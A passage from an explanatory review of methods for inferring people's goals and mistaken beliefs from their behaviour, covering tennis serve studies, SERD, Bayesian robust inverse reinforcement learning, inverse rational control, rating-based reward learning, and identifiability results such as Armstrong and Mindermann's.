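The problem becomes much smaller if a teacher already knows the common misunderstandings of a subject. Reddy and colleagues describe work by Anna Rafferty and colleagues that infers students' mistaken beliefs from their actions in settings such as educational games, then uses the result to personalize hints. Rafferty's method chooses from a list of candidate beliefs, whereas inverse soft Q-learning adjusts numbers on a continuous scale.

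To see why a list helps, imagine a student who is asked to find x in 2x + 3 = 11, so the goal is known, and writes 2x = 14. The student may know the rule and have slipped, or may think that a number keeps its sign when it moves to the other side of the equation. Suppose that students who know the rule make this error 5 percent of the time and students with the misconception make it 95 percent of the time. Each such error then multiplies the odds of the misconception by 19, and two multiply them by 361. A teacher can diagnose the student after a handful of exercises, whereas the simulations of inverse soft Q-learning used thousands of demonstrations.

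But if the student's real misconception isn't on the list, the method will pick the closest listed belief. The teacher can use the hint to check the diagnosis. If the student held the diagnosed belief, they should stop making the error once the teacher explains the rule. If the error continues, the student may have been acting only as if they held that belief.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

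Outside the laboratory, researchers need activities whose goal they can take for granted, and professional sport seems a good candidate. Rawat and Rust use *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), as an example of how a known reward makes it possible to identify beliefs. Anderson and colleagues examined whether elite players aim their serves to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game (the series of points in which one player serves) and 0 for losing it.

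The beliefs here are the chances that a serve in each direction will land in, and that the server will then win the point. Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances twice for each of ten pairs of players, using between 1,050 and 2,372 serves per pair. The first estimate used only the results of the serves, with no assumption about how servers choose. The second also had to make the server's choices of direction look sensible, given the goal and the exponential rule. Where the two differ, Anderson and colleagues treat the second as the server's mistaken belief. Because the second estimate has to fit both the results and the choices, it is a compromise between what happened and what the server seemed to expect.

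The servers varied their direction from serve to serve, as one would expect if they wanted to be unpredictable. If they were choosing well, each direction should have given them the same chance of winning, because otherwise they could have gained by using the best one more often. For most pairs, the directions were not equally good. The estimated values of β were very high, so random error could explain little of the variety. As with the guest who turned the lever right nine times out of ten, a reliable person who divides their choices must think the options are nearly equal. In the second set of estimates, the three directions therefore looked much more alike than they were.

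Anderson and colleagues then calculated the best strategy given the real chances. With it, Nadal could have won almost 92 percent of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71 percent. Djokovic could have won 94 percent against Nadal instead of 83, largely by aiming his first serves at Nadal's backhand. The gains are this large because small advantages add up over a game. A server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins 62 percent of games. The gains remained when the researchers randomly varied the estimated chances within their margins of error.

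The study also tested how far ahead the servers plan, and the beliefs it inferred depended on this. If Murray plans for the whole service game, his choices against Djokovic make sense only if he expects to win 58 percent of those games, although he actually won 72 percent. If he plans only for the current point, the beliefs that explain his choices imply 72 percent, so his apparent pessimism came from wrongly assuming that he plans for the whole game. Planning for the whole game best explained the choices in one of the ten pairs, planning for the point in four, and planning for the single serve in three. In the other two, a model that described the choices without any goal did better.

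Anderson and colleagues blame the missed opportunities more on false beliefs than on short-sighted planning. If Murray knew the real chances, he could win 86 percent of his service games against Djokovic by thinking one point at a time, and only 87 percent by planning for the whole game.

Anderson and colleagues calculated the gains assuming that the receiver doesn't react, but they acknowledge that a real opponent would notice the change and adapt. Nadal might know which serve currently works best against Djokovic and avoid overusing it so that it keeps working. What looks like a false belief about the present would then be a correct belief about how the opponent will respond. Players may also know things about their health or stamina during a match that the data don't show. The researchers suggest a field experiment to test whether the recommended strategies win more games.

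### When the known goal is wrong

Every method described so far also depends on the person actually having the goal that the observer thinks they have. In tennis, even that is open to doubt. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used records from the same public database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve is more likely to win the point at once but also more likely to miss. Players serve more cautiously than they should if they only want to win points, particularly on the second serve. Dupuy assumes that they know their own abilities and choose perfectly, and explains the caution by a preference for winning points through rallies:

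value of a serving strategy = chance of winning the point + w × chance of winning it through a rally

The estimated weight *w* was above zero for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76. It was significantly below zero for only three. Without this preference, the average player's share of points won on serve would rise by 0.4 percentage points. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

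Dupuy studies how much risk players take when serving, and Anderson and colleagues study where players aim the serve, so both could be right. But each starts from an assumption that excludes the other's explanation. A player who serves too cautiously may enjoy rallies, or may overestimate their chances of winning them. Researchers who assume that players only want to win will attribute the caution to a false belief, while those who assume that players' beliefs are correct will attribute it to an unusual goal. Dupuy supports his reading with players' statements that they want to enjoy themselves on court. He also notes that top players spend about 90 percent of their training time on rallies, although they win about 45 percent of their service points with serves that the opponent fails to return. Neither is strong evidence. Players may, for example, practise rallies more because rallies are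 harder to master.

Laboratory tasks have the same weakness. A reviewer of Reddy and colleagues' paper asked how anyone could get a person to pursue a given reward function outside a game, but even in a game it isn't certain that players will pursue it. The reward function for Lunar Lander penalized speed, tilting and moving away from the landing site, and it included a bonus for landing and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. The players learned the rules, but they may not have minded speed and tilt as much as the penalties implied, and a player who doesn't mind flying fast looks much like one who thinks the game is slow.

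Such a mistake carries over to the goals that the observer infers later. Suppose the puck player knows the friction is 0.2 but, when asked to hit the mark at 4 metres, aims for 3 because they would rather fall short than overshoot. The observer will conclude that the player believes the friction is 0.15. When the player later aims for a target of their own 10 metres away, the observer will infer that they want the puck to go 13.3 metres, and a machine that tries to help will send it that far.

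## Estimating the goal and the beliefs at the same time

Nobody can ask a wild animal to aim for a mark, and recordings of drivers or surgeons rarely include a statement of what each person was trying to do. Without a known-goal task, the observer has to infer the reward function R and the internal dynamics model T̂ from the same actions:

P(R, T̂ | data) ∝ P(R, T̂) · Π P(a | s, R, T̂), multiplied over the observed states and actions.

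Different combinations of goal and belief often make the demonstrator's actions equally probable. The observer can then choose between these combinations only with the prior, P(R, T̂), or by limiting in advance which goals and beliefs to consider.

Limiting the possible goals to a small set can be enough to identify both the goal and the belief. Suppose the floor has marks at 3, 5 and 10 metres, and the puck player always aims at one of them, but the observer doesn't know which. From one push, the observer can infer only the product of the intended distance and the friction coefficient μ that the player believes in. If that product is 1 metre, the player may believe that μ is 0.1 and be aiming for 10 metres, 0.2 and aiming for 5, or 0.33 and aiming for 3. If the product for the next push is 0.5 metres, the possible beliefs are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.17. Only 0.1 is on both lists, so the player aimed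 for 10 metres and then for 5.

This depends on where the marks are. If they were at 2.5, 5 and 10 metres, the same two pushes would also fit a player who believes μ is 0.2 and aimed for 5 metres and then 2.5. It also depends on the player's belief staying the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes a fixed policy.

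### Exchanging a belief for a preference

If the observer puts no restrictions on the reward or the beliefs, any belief can stand in for any other. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. Take a person with reward R and beliefs T̂, whose values Q and V satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Now pick any other beliefs T̃ and change the reward to

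R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [T̂(s′ | s, a) − T̃(s′ | s, a)] V(s′), summed over next states s′.

The change in the reward exactly cancels the change in the beliefs, so Q, V and the probability of every action stay the same.

The guest wants hot water and wrongly thinks that turning the lever right will produce it. If hot water is worth 1, cold water is worth 0 and γ is 0.9, then turning right is worth 0.9 to the guest and turning left is worth 0. An observer who assumes that the guest understands the tap can explain the same values by attributing to the guest a reward of 0.9 for the act of turning the lever right and −0.9 for turning it left. Under this explanation, the guest still wants hot water but prefers turning the lever right strongly enough to accept cold water.

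The observer can rule out this explanation by assuming that people care about the water, not the lever. But a guest who wants cold water and knows how the tap works would still behave the same way.

### Learning about places nobody visited

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt at joint estimation, but its purpose was to learn about the real environment from few recordings. Experts mostly stay in good places and do sensible things there, so recordings of them show little directly about what would happen elsewhere. Their choices still give indirect evidence. If hikers regularly take the long way round a forest, the forest is probably hard to walk through, even if no recording shows anyone inside it.

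The method, known as SERD, starts from recorded states and actions, a list of features that the reward may depend on, and a general form for the dynamics. It distinguishes three unknowns, the reward R, the demonstrator's beliefs T̂ and the real dynamics T, and looks for the values that maximise

Σ log P(a | s, R, T̂) + Σ log T(s′ | s, a), summed over the recorded steps.

The first sum measures how well the goal and beliefs explain the person's choices. The second measures how well the dynamics explain what happened next. The algorithm works as follows:

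1. Estimate the dynamics by counting the recorded transitions, and start with random reward weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation to get the Q-values and the policy.
3. Calculate how much every Q-value would change if each unknown number changed slightly. A change in the dynamics of one place also affects the value of every route through it, so the algorithm repeats this calculation until the results settle.
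4. Move all the numbers a little in the direction that increases the total, and return to step 2.

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated traveller crossing a grid made from a satellite image. A step went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time on open ground, but only 30 percent in the forest. The traveller preferred roads and wanted to reach a particular square. With few demonstrations, the method estimated the dynamics more accurately than counting alone, and it predicted new journeys better than two IRL methods that relied on the counts. It also did better when the researchers moved the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

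In these experiments, the simulated traveller knew the terrain perfectly, and the researchers built this into the algorithm by setting T̂ equal to T. The results therefore don't show whether the method can detect a false belief. Setting the two equal also makes the problem much easier, because every recorded transition then counts as evidence about what the traveller believed. If T̂ is separate from T, the second sum gives no information about T̂, and the first has to determine both R and T̂. If the beliefs are false but the algorithm treats them as true, its estimates will be a compromise between what happened and what the person expected, like the second set of estimates for the tennis players.

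### Assuming that the demonstrator is mostly right

Wei and colleagues provide a setting between these extremes. They add a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely, and look for the R and T̂ that maximise the average of

log P(a | s, R, T̂) + λ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps. The number λ represents how accurate the observer thinks the demonstrator's beliefs are. At λ = 0, the person may believe anything. At λ = 1, the formula is the one that Herman and colleagues' experiments used, with beliefs and reality set equal. As λ grows, the estimated beliefs have to match the recorded transitions more and more closely.

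Suppose a guest fills ten baths for somebody else and never finds out which water came out. The guest turns the lever right for nine of them, and the observer sees cold water each time. With β = 3, two explanations fit these choices equally well. Either the guest wants hot water and is 87 percent sure that right is hot, or the guest wants cold water and is 87 percent sure that right is cold. Any λ above zero makes the prior favour the second explanation, because it gives the guest more accurate beliefs. If the guest wanted hot water, the observer will therefore infer the wrong goal.

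More varied behaviour can change this. Suppose the guest also fills ten kettles from a pair of clearly labelled taps and chooses hot for nine of them, and the observer assumes that the guest wants the same kind of water every time. Maximising the formula now gives:

| λ | Inferred goal | How likely the guest thinks it is that turning right gives hot water |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | hot water | 76% |
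| 1 | hot water | 53% |
| 3 | hot water | 28% |
| 10 | hot or cold (a tie) | 0% |

A small λ gives the right goal and roughly the right belief. As λ increases, the observer still infers the right goal for a while but increasingly underestimates how wrong the guest's belief is. At λ = 10, the observer is sure that the guest understands the lever, so it has to conclude that either the nine cold baths or the nine hot kettles were accidents, and it cannot tell which.

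Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where a simulated expert walked from the bottom left corner to the top right. They expressed the reward for each square as the probability that it was the target, so the true value for the top right corner was 1. The estimate for that corner was 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. A conventional method, which first fits the dynamics to the transitions and then infers the reward, gave 0.36.

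With the lowest λ, the algorithm also inferred that the expert held impossible beliefs. When the researchers simulated journeys under the estimated dynamics, many included diagonal steps, which the grid didn't allow, and these steps tended to point towards the goal. The algorithm can explain the expert's actions by raising the estimated reward for the squares they lead to or by estimating that the expert expected them to lead somewhere better. Without a strong prior, it does some of each. Wei and colleagues regard the lowest λ as roughly equivalent to SERD. That is true of the general version of SERD, which models the expert's beliefs separately, but not of the version used in Herman and colleagues' experiments.

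The expert knew how this grid worked, so a high λ was the correct assumption. The experiment didn't include anyone with a false belief, for whom a high λ would have been a mistake.

### Why this assumption makes a robot cautious

Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in robots that have to learn from recordings alone. Such a robot learns a model of the environment and practises inside it. The model may be badly wrong about situations the recordings don't cover, and the robot may find a plan that works in the model only because of those errors. Other methods prevent this by penalising the robot for entering unfamiliar situations, but somebody has to design the penalty. Wei and colleagues found that a high λ makes the robot cautious without such a penalty.

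The reason lies in the formula for the person's choices. With β = 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). When one writes out Q with the soft Bellman equation and adds up these terms along a whole journey, discounting later ones, the value expected at each step cancels the value of the state that follows, as long as the person's expectations are right on average. What remains is

total discounted reward the demonstrator collects − V(s₀)

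where V(s₀) is the value of the starting point to someone who believes T̂. A high λ makes T̂ accurate wherever there are recordings, so the cancellation works. But T̂ is still free to vary everywhere else. The first term doesn't depend on T̂, so the algorithm can increase the total only by lowering V(s₀), and it does this by making the untried alternatives look as bad as possible.

Suppose someone walks home over a bridge every day, although crossing the frozen river would be quicker, and no recording shows anyone on the ice. The walker's choice is easiest to explain if they think the ice would break, so the estimated model T̂ predicts that it would. A robot trained in this model learns to use the bridge, which is a sensible precaution when nobody has tested the ice.

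The method did well on three standard tasks in which a simulated robot has to run, hop or walk. Wei and colleagues gave the learner ten runs by an expert program and a larger set of recordings from which to learn the dynamics. They tried three of these larger sets for each task. In six of the nine cases, at least one of their two algorithms outperformed the existing methods, and in two others the differences were very small. The exception was a case where the larger set contained few situations like the expert's, and they suspect that the method was too cautious there. The version that solves the full problem usually scored higher than the simplified version designed for high λ, but its training was less stable.

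### A good score with the wrong goal

None of this shows that the method identified what the expert wanted or believed. The walker may think the ice is safe but like the view from the bridge, or may never have considered the ice. In every case, the ice would break under the estimated T̂, because T̂ describes the worst possibility consistent with the recordings.

The score cannot reveal such an error either, because every pair of reward and beliefs produced by the exchange formula leads to the same policy and so gets the same score. In the puck example, one robot correctly infers that the player wants 10 metres and believes μ is 0.1, while another infers that the player wants 5 metres and knows μ is 0.2. If each robot practises in its model of the player's beliefs, both will push at 4.4 metres per second and both pucks will stop after 5 metres.

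To reach 10 metres, the first robot has to combine the inferred goal with the real friction. But Wei and colleagues' algorithms use T̂ both to explain the expert's choices and to train the robot, and one T̂ can suit both purposes only if the expert's beliefs are true. Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the robot can fall short of the expert. When γ is close to 1, errors in T̂ raise this limit much more than errors in the policy do. T̂ should therefore match reality if the robot is to score well, even though it should match the demonstrator's mistaken beliefs if the aim is to understand them.

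For the simulated tasks, Wei and colleagues used expert programs trained in the same environments and gave them no false beliefs. They leave finding priors that suit biased human demonstrators to future work.

### Searching a family of simulated animals

Neuroscientists, by contrast, mainly want to know how an animal thinks a task works. They usually know how it actually works, because they designed it. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) assume that an animal makes the best choices it can according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. They describe such behaviour as rational but not optimal. Their method extends earlier work by Zhengwei Wu and others, which could handle only discrete choices.

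They represent the animal's goal and beliefs as a short list of numbers, θ, which describe its rewards, how it thinks its actions affect the world and how noisy it thinks its senses are. The same equations apply to every animal, with different values of θ. This replaces Wei and colleagues' prior. The method does not favour accurate beliefs over inaccurate ones, but it can infer only mistaken beliefs that θ can describe.

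The example is a virtual reality experiment in which an animal has to catch fireflies. A firefly flashes briefly on the ground and disappears. The animal steers towards where it saw the flash and gets a reward if it stops close enough. The ground has no landmarks, so the animal has to work out where it is from how fast the ground's texture seems to flow past. Small errors in its estimated speed add up along the way.

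Kwon and colleagues train a single pair of neural networks to cover every possible θ, because solving this task separately for each one would take far too long. One network chooses actions, the other estimates how good they are, and both take θ as an input. Each training round uses a new random θ, so the networks learn how an animal with any combination of goals and beliefs in the family would behave. During each round, a Kalman filter tracks where the simulated animal thinks it is and how sure it is.

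The researchers can then fit θ to a real or simulated animal. They know its path and its actions but not what it perceived, so the method fills in the gap by simulation:

1. Start with a guess at θ.
2. Simulate 50 sequences of perceptions that an animal with this θ could have had on the recorded path, and work out where each sequence would have led it to think it was.
3. Adjust θ to increase Σ [log O(o | s, θ) + log π(a | b, θ)], averaged over the 50 sequences. The first term is the probability of perceiving *o* in the real state *s*, and the second is the probability of the recorded action given the animal's estimate of its position, *b*.
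4. Repeat from step 2 with the new θ until it stops changing.

The recorded transitions don't appear in the formula in step 3. They depend on how the world really works, which the experimenters already know, so they contain no direct evidence about the animal's beliefs.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated animals that each chased 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 recorded moments per chase. The estimates of θ closely matched the true values. This is better evidence than a task score because it compares the inferred goals and beliefs with the real ones. But the simulated animals belonged to the family that the method searched, and the paper doesn't apply the method to real animals.

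A real animal might differ from all the simulated ones. Suppose a monkey stops 2.5 metres beyond a firefly that was 10 metres away. It may think it is moving at four-fifths of its real speed, or it may prefer to stop that far past the target. A firefly 5 metres away distinguishes the two, because a monkey that misjudges its speed will overshoot by 1.25 metres, while one that prefers to overshoot will do so by 2.5 metres again. But if θ has no number for a preference for overshooting, the method can only explain that preference's effects by adjusting other numbers, such as those for the monkey's beliefs about speed.

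### Comparing joint estimation with known goals

Reddy and colleagues tested joint estimation on the grid with scrambled direction keys, using a variant of SERD that allowed the users' beliefs to differ from the real dynamics. It did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method, which learned the users' beliefs first. They also say that their own algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

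The two-stage method had more information because it used demonstrations of tasks with known goals. The comparison therefore mostly shows how valuable that information is, not that joint estimation makes poor use of the information it has.

The grid also shows the ambiguity that the joint method had to resolve. Suppose a user thinks every key moves in the opposite direction from the one it really does, and wants to reach the top right corner. Except at the edges of the grid, this user moves exactly like someone who understands the keys and wants to reach the bottom left. But if the user wants to reach the centre, they will move away from it wherever they start. No single destination explains this if the user understands the keys, so an observer who assumes that every user has one destination can infer that this user has the keys reversed.

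Reddy and colleagues didn't assume this. They let the inferred reward have a separate value for every square, so a user who moves away from the centre might instead understand the keys and dislike the centre. This flexibility lets the method handle more goals, but it also gives the method more ways to mistake the effects of a false belief for a preference.

### Ratings from people who misjudge a robot

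A person can also reveal a false belief by judging someone else's actions. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids the living room. An owner who doesn't know about this problem gives it a low rating. If the robot assumes the owner knows about the problem, it may learn to go into the living room and get stuck.

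Their method infers the reward and the person's beliefs about the robot from such ratings. It assumes that the person imagines what the robot ought to do, given those beliefs, and compares this with what the robot did:

expected rating = highest possible rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

where π is the policy the person has in mind and *n* is the number of steps. On a ten-point scale, a robot whose three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under this policy should get a rating of about 4.3.

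The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights and another over the person's beliefs. It draws samples from both, works out the policy and ratings each sample implies, and shifts the distributions towards the samples that best predict the real ratings. The priors limit how far the distributions shift.

Gong and Zhang tested the method on a grid with a good square in one corner and a bad one in another. One kind of simulated person had up and down reversed, and another had all four directions rotated. The table gives the distance between the estimates and the truth, so lower numbers are better.

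| Method | Reward (up and down reversed) | Reward (rotated) | Beliefs (up and down reversed) | Beliefs (rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | 12.2 | 12.6 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Variant of SERD adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 24.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, assuming correct beliefs | 23.3 | 28.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

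When the directions were reversed, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred roughly the opposite of the true preferences. The estimates from both joint methods moved in the right direction. This is more encouraging than Reddy and colleagues' comparison, but the conditions were easier. The reward depended only on the distance to two known squares, the ratings covered random behaviour from all over the grid, and the simulated people rated much as the method assumes. Even under these conditions, the best method reduced the error in the reward by only about half.

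The researchers also asked people online to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but could make it spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, with 12 people in each group after the researchers removed careless responses. Before seeing their robot in action, the humanoid group thought it more likely to spill the coffee than the other group thought theirs was (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid group also said they cared more about their robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

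The joint method inferred from the ratings alone that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, as they had said. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite. This is some of the little evidence that joint estimation works on real people, but it tests only whether the method orders two small groups correctly. Gong and Zhang argue that the known impossibility results don't apply to their method because it assumes a particular way of planning, but they accept that several combinations of reward and belief may still fit the same ratings.

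A later experiment from the same group tested the premise on more people. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They randomly told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The elf never moved, so participants could not learn from the outcome. Participants chose between pairs of routes, dragged routes to correct them, and placed obstacles to interrupt the elf's plans.

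Everyone had the same goal, but those who thought the ground was slippery favoured routes farther from the holes. The instructions shifted people's choices by about one standard deviation. A robot that assumed everyone understood the ground would have attributed the difference in their choices to a difference in their goals. Asking for a different kind of feedback wouldn't have helped, because the effect was similar for all three kinds.

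The participants also rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. Changes in this rating accounted for just over half of the effect when the pictures showed grass and about a third when they showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single question didn't capture, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers had tried to avoid the second problem by wording the instructions as facts about the ground.

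Shaheen and colleagues have published data that would make a useful test for joint estimation, although they don't try to infer anyone's goal from the feedback themselves. The experimenters set the goal and manipulated the beliefs. To pass, a method that received only the feedback would have to infer the same goal for both groups and attribute the difference in their feedback to their beliefs about the ground.

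## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goal from skill

Every joint estimation method described so far relies on constraints set in advance, such as a short list of features or a prior that favours accurate beliefs. Without such constraints, many different goals may fit even unlimited data. Part of this ambiguity would remain even if the demonstrator never made a mistake.

### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

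Some changes to a reward function never affect what a perfect demonstrator does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each value and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and someone with these values would act the same way in every possible environment. The difference is like counting in cents instead of dollars. (For a demonstrator who errs, β has to change along with the scale.)

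Other changes move reward from one part of a journey to another. Take any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, with zero for states where the journey ends. Potential shaping replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a journey, the bonus for entering each state cancels the penalty for leaving it. The total for every journey from a given starting point therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

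Suppose a person in the hall wants to reach the lounge, which is worth 10 to them, and can go through the kitchen or the study. With γ = 0.9, either route is worth 9. If the kitchen has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, entering the kitchen earns 4.5, and going on from there to the lounge earns 5 instead of 10. The route through the kitchen is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so an observer can't tell whether this person cares only about the lounge or gets part of their satisfaction from entering the kitchen.

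Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer with unlimited data, who knows both the dynamics and β, still cannot determine about the reward. If the demonstrator follows the exponential rule, only two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action has several possible results, because the person's choices depend only on the average reward. If a drinks machine gives tea or coffee with equal probability, someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0 will use it just as often as someone who values each at 1. A perfect demonstrator leaves more ambiguity than a noisy one, because perfect choices show which action is best but not by how much.

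These ambiguities are harmless for a robot that works in the same environment as the person, but they can mislead it elsewhere. Suppose a robot learns the house's shaped rewards as rewards for actions: 4.5 for taking the left door, which leads to the kitchen, 5 for walking on from the kitchen, and 10 for walking on from the study. In another house, the left door leads to the study and the right door to the kitchen. The robot values the left door at 4.5 + 0.9 × 10, or 13.5, and the right door at 4.5, while the person would still value both at 9. Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions when the dynamics change. A reward for entering the kitchen through either door would have carried over correctly.

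Watching the demonstrator in several environments can resolve much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that if rewards depend only on the state and the observer can choose the environments, a few are enough to determine a perfect demonstrator's rewards, apart from the scale and an added constant. But they assume that the demonstrator understands every new environment immediately, which may not be true of a person.

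### More unknowns than observations

In an environment with 3 states and 2 actions, a policy gives the probability of the first action in each state, and the probability of the other action follows from it. Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour therefore gives us just 3 numbers.

Describing the person's beliefs about the dynamics takes 12 numbers, because each of the 6 state-action pairs has probabilities for 3 next states, and any two of those determine the third. The rewards can add 6 more, one for each pair. Fixing the reward of one action in every state removes potential shaping but still leaves 3 rewards. The observer must therefore infer at least 15 numbers from 3.

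With *n* states and *m* actions, behaviour provides n(m − 1) independent probabilities, while beliefs about transitions contain nm(n − 1), so the gap widens as the environment grows. Rawat and Rust make a similar comparison, but their total is higher because it includes the transition probabilities that are determined by the others, since each set must sum to one. These counts only suggest how large the ambiguity is, but the exchange formula from Wei and colleagues confirms it.

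Watching the person pursue more goals isn't enough to identify their beliefs if those goals are also unknown. Each new goal supplies 3 more choice probabilities but adds at least 3 unknown rewards, so the added data can't also determine the beliefs. The puck player's beliefs could be identified only because the observer knew where the marks on the floor were.

An observer who knows a person's goals may still be unable to fully determine their beliefs about the environment. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, imagines an observer who knows which actions the person would think best under every possible reward for states and actions. In an environment with 3 states and 2 actions, the beliefs that fit this knowledge can still form a six-dimensional family, down from 12 dimensions without it.

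For example, suppose two people each look after a plant that is either healthy or wilting each day. Ann believes that watering raises the chance of a healthy plant tomorrow by 20 percentage points, and that being healthy today raises it by 75 points. Ben believes that watering raises the chance by 50 points and that today's health makes no difference. Ann therefore expects watering to have a smaller but longer-lasting effect than Ben does. If γ = 0.8 and each healthy day is worth 1, watering every day is worth 0.4 more to each of them than skipping only today. They would still make the same choices as each other if the value of a healthy plant or the effort of watering changed.

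A bet on whether a wilting plant will be healthy the day after they water it would distinguish Ann from Ben, because Ann must put the chance at 25 percent or less and Ben at 50 percent or more. Batra proves that rewards like the bet's payoff, which depend on both the action and its result, identify almost all possible beliefs. An observer who only wants to know what Ann or Ben is trying to achieve with the plant doesn't need the bet, because attributing either set of beliefs to them leads to the same conclusions about their goal. The beliefs matter more when the observer has to predict their behaviour in a different environment.

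### A person who may have the keys reversed

Unknown beliefs can hide the goal even when there are only two possible goals and two possible beliefs. Suppose a person uses two arrow keys to move a cursor towards a target on the left or the right, without seeing the result. The observer considers the two targets equally likely and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the person mistakenly believes the keys are reversed. The person has a 90 percent chance of pressing the key they believe will move the cursor towards their target.

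If the person wants to go left, the probability that they press the left key is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If they want to go right, it is 0.26. After one left press, the observer should therefore give the left target a probability of 0.74. The table compares this observer's conclusions, as the person keeps pressing left, with those of an observer who assumes that everyone understands the keys.

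| Left presses in a row | Probability of the left target, if the keys may be reversed | Probability of the left target, if the observer rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 90% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 79.9% | 99.9% |
| No end of them | 80% | 100% |

The presses quickly rule out all but two explanations: the person wants to go left and understands the keys, or wants to go right and has them reversed. Both predict each further press equally well, so the odds between them stay at the observer's starting assumption of 4 to 1. If the person were more reliable, the observer would become 80 percent confident that the target is on the left sooner, but would never become more confident than that. If the observer had started with a 50 percent chance that the person had the keys reversed, the observer would have learned nothing about the target from the presses.

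Random errors alone would not limit how certain an observer could be about the person's goal. An observer who knows that the person understands the keys can become as certain as they like, even if the person presses the wrong key 40 percent of the time.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the argument to every possible kind of mistake. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into a policy. The observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. The remaining task is to split the policy, π, into a planner and a reward function such that

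p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore rules out no goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Since every reward function fits the behaviour, a machine built to help the person can't rule any of them out, and it can go badly wrong. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have earned for the person and the reward it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. For example, a machine that runs the tap for a guest may choose hot water, choose cold water or toss a coin. Whichever it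 does, the guest might have a preference that makes the water wrong at least half the time.

The theorem depends on allowing arbitrary planners, including absurd ones that ignore what the person wants, and it is reasonable to exclude those. If the observer knows the planner exactly, the theorem no longer applies, and for the standard planner only the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe remain. But excluding absurd planners helps less when several ordinary ones are possible. Both people in the arrow-key example behave sensibly given their beliefs, and the observer still can't tell which way they want to go.

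In poker, even opposite goals can plausibly explain the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that she is rational in both cases. One could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but inferring her goal would still require assumptions about how she thinks.

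Asking people to compare outcomes, instead of watching them act, leads to a similar result. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a choice between two options as depending on their rewards, the attention the person pays to those rewards, and a default tendency to pick one option regardless of reward. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 1.4. An observer who thinks that B is worth 1 more than A to this person, and that the person pays full attention, can explain the choices with a default of 2.4 in favour of A. If the observer places no limits on attention and defaults, every reward function fits the answers, so neither more data nor a larger model will identify the right one.

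### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether Occam's razor would also pick out the right goal. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of both.

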